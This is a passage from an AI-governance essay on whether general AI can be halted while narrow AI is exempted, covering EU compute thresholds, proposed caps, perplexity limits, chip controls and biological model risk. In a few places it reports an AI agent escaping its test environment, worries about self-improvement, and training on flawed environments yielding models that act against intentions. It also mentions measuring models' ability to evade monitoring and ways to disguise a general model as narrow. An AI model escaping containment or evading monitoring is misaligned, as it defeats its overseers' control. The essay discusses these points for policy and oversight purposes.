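In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour a longer wait. He also objects that it does not discuss consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says he left future generations for later work and that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

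Narrow AI could change Bostrom's answer by making the wait for superintelligence less deadly. He accepts that a medical breakthrough, perhaps from specialised AI, could push the best launch date back considerably. In his example, people become confident that within five years medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today.

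Smaller improvements would also matter. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, halving the death rate would lengthen the best delay from 9.4 years to about 15 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 10%. A charity that funds narrow medical AI would therefore help people wait for safer general AI, as well as helping patients directly.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the estimate could change his conclusion. Bostrom says only that it is more plausible if general AI is still decades away. The evidence from AlphaFold and drug trials gives little reason to expect narrow AI to halve the death rate within ten years. A drug that enters trials in 2027 would probably not reach most patients until the 2030s, so narrow AI would do little to reduce the harm from delaying general AI by a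 few years. If the delay lasted twenty years or more, narrow AI could reduce the harm a good deal.

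## Whether generality can be held back in practice

A government that wanted to halt general AI but allow narrow tools would need a rule to tell them apart and a way to enforce it. The European Union already has such a rule, though it imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and does not ban the models.

### How European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it meets two conditions:

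1. Its training used more than 10²³ FLOP.
2. It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

Neither condition measures breadth directly. The Commission chose those outputs because a model that produces them can usually do many different tasks. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best approach for now. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and raised it after a public consultation.

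The final threshold is low. A model with a billion weights would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts worked from eight small models, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

A model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it lacks "significant generality", and a model below it may count if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines don't define "significant generality", as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out, so disputed cases still depend on judging whether a model is general enough, which the rule was supposed to settle.

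The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act itself.

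### Three models under the European test

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | 10²⁴ | Proteins | Outside the rules |
| A large weather model (invented) | 10²⁴ | Temperature, wind and so on | Outside the rules |
| A coding model with 5 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data (invented) | 3 × 10²³ | Text | General-purpose |

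ESM3 used ten times the threshold compute, but a string of amino acids is not language in the ordinary sense. Tetra-1 Preview, which reasons in words and generates protein shapes, would meet the language condition and would probably come under the rules if its training used enough compute. If other developers also combine proteins and language, the rules will cover more biological models, which seems reasonable because such models are broader.

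The rules are also lenient toward scientists who adapt an existing general model. These scientists become responsible for the model as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. A laboratory adapting a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to retrain it for biology without becoming a provider, and the original developer would keep its own duties.

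The weather model is the easiest of the three cases, because the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task that probably falls outside their scope.

The coding model counts as general because code is text. With 2 trillion tokens of training data instead of 10 trillion, it would have used 6 × 10²² FLOP and stayed below the threshold, although it might have had much the same range of skills. Its developer could ask for an exception, but the wide range of programming tasks would weaken its case. Treating coding models as general may still be the right result for a government worried about automated AI research.

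The European test therefore separates scientific models from chatbots fairly well, but so far companies have had little reason to disguise a general model as a narrow one. Having a model classed as general only requires them to write documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If the law banned general models, they would have a very strong reason to disguise them.

### Caps, licences and liability

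The main limit in Aguirre's proposed ban is on computation, however broad a model's abilities are. No AI model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The total would include the training of any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or used as a teacher, so developers could not reset the count by distilling a large model into a small one. Aguirre intends these caps to prevent superintelligence, and he expects regulators to adjust them.

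Below the caps, a system's breadth would strongly affect how it is regulated. Developers of systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a government's approval before training. They would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the system did even if nobody could show they had been careless. A system strong in two of these properties, such as a driverless car, would need registration and an independent audit. AlphaFold, which is strong only in intelligence, would need nothing before training and perhaps a safety review before use.

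A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was narrow, which Aguirre defines as having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that it was specifically designed and trained for. It could also escape strict liability by showing that the system was weak, or that it was passive and would stay passive after modest changes. A chatbot that needed only scaffolding to become an agent would not meet the last condition. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers because they know far more than a regulator about how they trained a model.

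*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and would bring all frontier AI development into a single international body and prohibit certain kinds of system. Aguirre supports that plan too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, tracks AI chips and stops research that could lead to superintelligence. An international agency could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and driverless cars. These exceptions would be necessary because the cap is low enough to forbid some purely scientific models.

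| Threshold (FLOP) | Who uses or proposes it | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre, as a cap | None known |
| 10²⁶ | California, as a trigger for regulation | Grok 4, but not most of the Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU, for systemic risk | Grok 4 and probably many other general models |
| 10²⁴ | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a cap | Evo 2, a DNA model, as well |

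A high cap does not restrict narrow AI, so no one has to define it. As the cap is lowered, the definition and the judgement of whoever grants exceptions matter more.

### Why compute caps wear out

Better training methods let developers build equally good models with less computing power, so any fixed cap becomes weaker. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then

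years until a model fits under the cap = ln(compute it needs now ÷ cap) ÷ ln(g)

Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that now needs ten times the cap would fit under it in two and a half years. A regulator could lower the cap by the same factor every year, but a cap that started at 10²⁷ would then fall to the compute used to train Evo 2 in about seven years. Biologists would also be making such models more efficient, so the cap might not restrict them until later.

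Aguirre's numbers already look too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI. His proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of these models. They might also have escaped strict liability, because Aguirre would exempt models below a compute threshold that could be as high as a tenth of the cap. He wrote in March 2025, so the fault is more in the figures than in the idea, but it shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

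McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) also reports. He expects AI to find more of them as it takes over more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

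The disclosure is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN describes a plan in which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs only 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of how much computing its training uses. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

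Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

loss = average over tokens of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

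Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter general models, so their plan is to pace general AI, not to replace it with narrow AI. But a limit based on perplexity across a wide range of text would exempt narrow systems without a list of exceptions, because predicting text on every subject takes broad knowledge. A weather model can't predict text at all, and a model trained only on computer code would predict text on most other subjects badly.

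The measure also reflects better pre-training methods, which a compute cap misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

Losses per token are hard to compare across companies because their models split text differently. As Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 84. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.84 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

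Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shared Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of common measures, but objected to relying on this one, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The figures below are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

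| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as good. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

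In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would move their effort to whatever the limit did not cover.

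Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. The last two measures concern danger more than breadth. A narrow system that only improved training methods would rightly score high on the third measure, but a rule that exempted narrow AI might allow it.

None of this is close to an enforceable rule. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

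### Chips and false labels

Chips used to forecast the weather can also train a chatbot, so an exemption for narrow AI would leave many people with the equipment to train general AI. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of the best Nvidia chips of early 2025, worth around $5 million, could run AI models at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If 1,000 of these chips could train a model at the same speed per chip, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Training is slower in practice, but a drug company or a weather agency could afford 1,000 chips.

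Aguirre's answer is to build controls into the chips themselves. An inspector could check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply, because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the reply ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a signal within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licence.

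These controls limit how much computing somebody does, but they can't distinguish a weather model from a chatbot. "Attested training" could, because the chips produce a cryptographic proof that a training run used particular code, data and amounts of compute. An inspector would still have to examine the approved data, but could then confirm that a supposed protein model was trained on protein data and not on internet text, which would be much stronger evidence than the developer's promise.

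Such controls would be easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips. ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware needed for a first version of the controls. Even if they don't, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing so fast that a rule covering only new chips would reach most of the stock within about a year. But a halt would slow chip sales, so older chips would remain a large share of the stock for longer.

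There are also few frontier developers, so inspectors can watch them closely. This works best at the start of a halt. As training a dangerous model takes less compute, more organisations become able to do it, and inspectors would have to watch them too. Companies could also move abroad, which is why Aguirre wants the United States and China to agree first and then press other countries to join.

A separate problem is that a company could train a broad model, restrict it to questions about chemistry and register it as a chemistry tool. Asking it about Roman history would not reveal this if the company had trained it to fail such questions. But methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model are often easy to undo, so an inspector could briefly retrain a copy on unrelated text and test it again. If the copy could then answer the history questions, the model was never narrow, because a model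 trained only on chemistry would have no knowledge of history to recover.

Such a test would catch the crudest cheating. It would help less with a coding model, because nobody agrees on how much general knowledge coding requires, or with a group of narrow systems that together do what a general one would.

### What general models earn

The companies that would have to accept these limits have a lot to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by selling access to general models, and Aguirre says they are pursuing a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. He also notes that AI companies usually say they favour reasonable regulation but then oppose the particular bill being proposed.

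Strict liability is supposed to change the calculation. A company's expected bill is

expected cost = chance of harm × chance that a court makes the company pay × damages

Suppose a general model has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. If victims must prove carelessness and succeed one time in five, the developer's expected cost is $20 million. Under strict liability it is $100 million. The difference could persuade a company with a modest product to make it narrow, but it would matter little to one that spends nearly $10 billion on computing in a quarter, as Anthropic does. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Aguirre would therefore add personal liability for executives and let judges order a company to stop.

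He expects an AI industry to thrive under the caps, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, and these systems would still need huge numbers of chips. That is plausible for chip makers, but a company whose investors have paid for general AI would find the change much harder.

Companies sometimes hold back against their commercial interests. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks in November because of worries about self-improvement. Both companies kept selling their existing models, so these pauses cost them far less than a halt would. Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed so that careful companies do not fall behind, which implies that those companies can't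 be expected to hold back alone for long. The founders of Mechanize would add that competition between countries will defeat shared rules too.

### Narrow models that need rules of their own

A narrow model that helps scientists design proteins for medicines may also help someone design harmful ones. Most biological models use too little compute to reach the higher thresholds, and the European test for general-purpose models excludes them because they don't generate language. An exemption that protects useful science could therefore remove the only scrutiny some risky models would get.

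Aguirre recognises this and would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive. Similarly, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but set a threshold of 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3.

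Compute is a poor guide to biological risk, though. A small model trained on data from dangerous viruses could be more worrying than a large one trained on plant data. A better exemption would depend on the model's training data and what it can design. Developers could leave data about the most dangerous pathogens out of training and have outside experts test a model before release. For the riskiest models, developers could limit access to researchers whose identity and purpose they had checked.

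Open release makes general capabilities harder to hold back, because users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer can't recall it. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may publish. Applying such restrictions to all of biology would keep useful tools from many researchers, since free access is a large part of why so many biologists use AlphaFold's predictions. Restricting only the few models that experts judge dangerous would be better. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether the customer used a narrow model, a general one or none.

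The danger from narrow biological models also depends partly on general AI. A protein model is hard to use without training in biology and computing, but a general agent could run it for a novice. Restricting general agents would therefore make these models somewhat safer, though it would do little to stop a trained biologist from misusing them.
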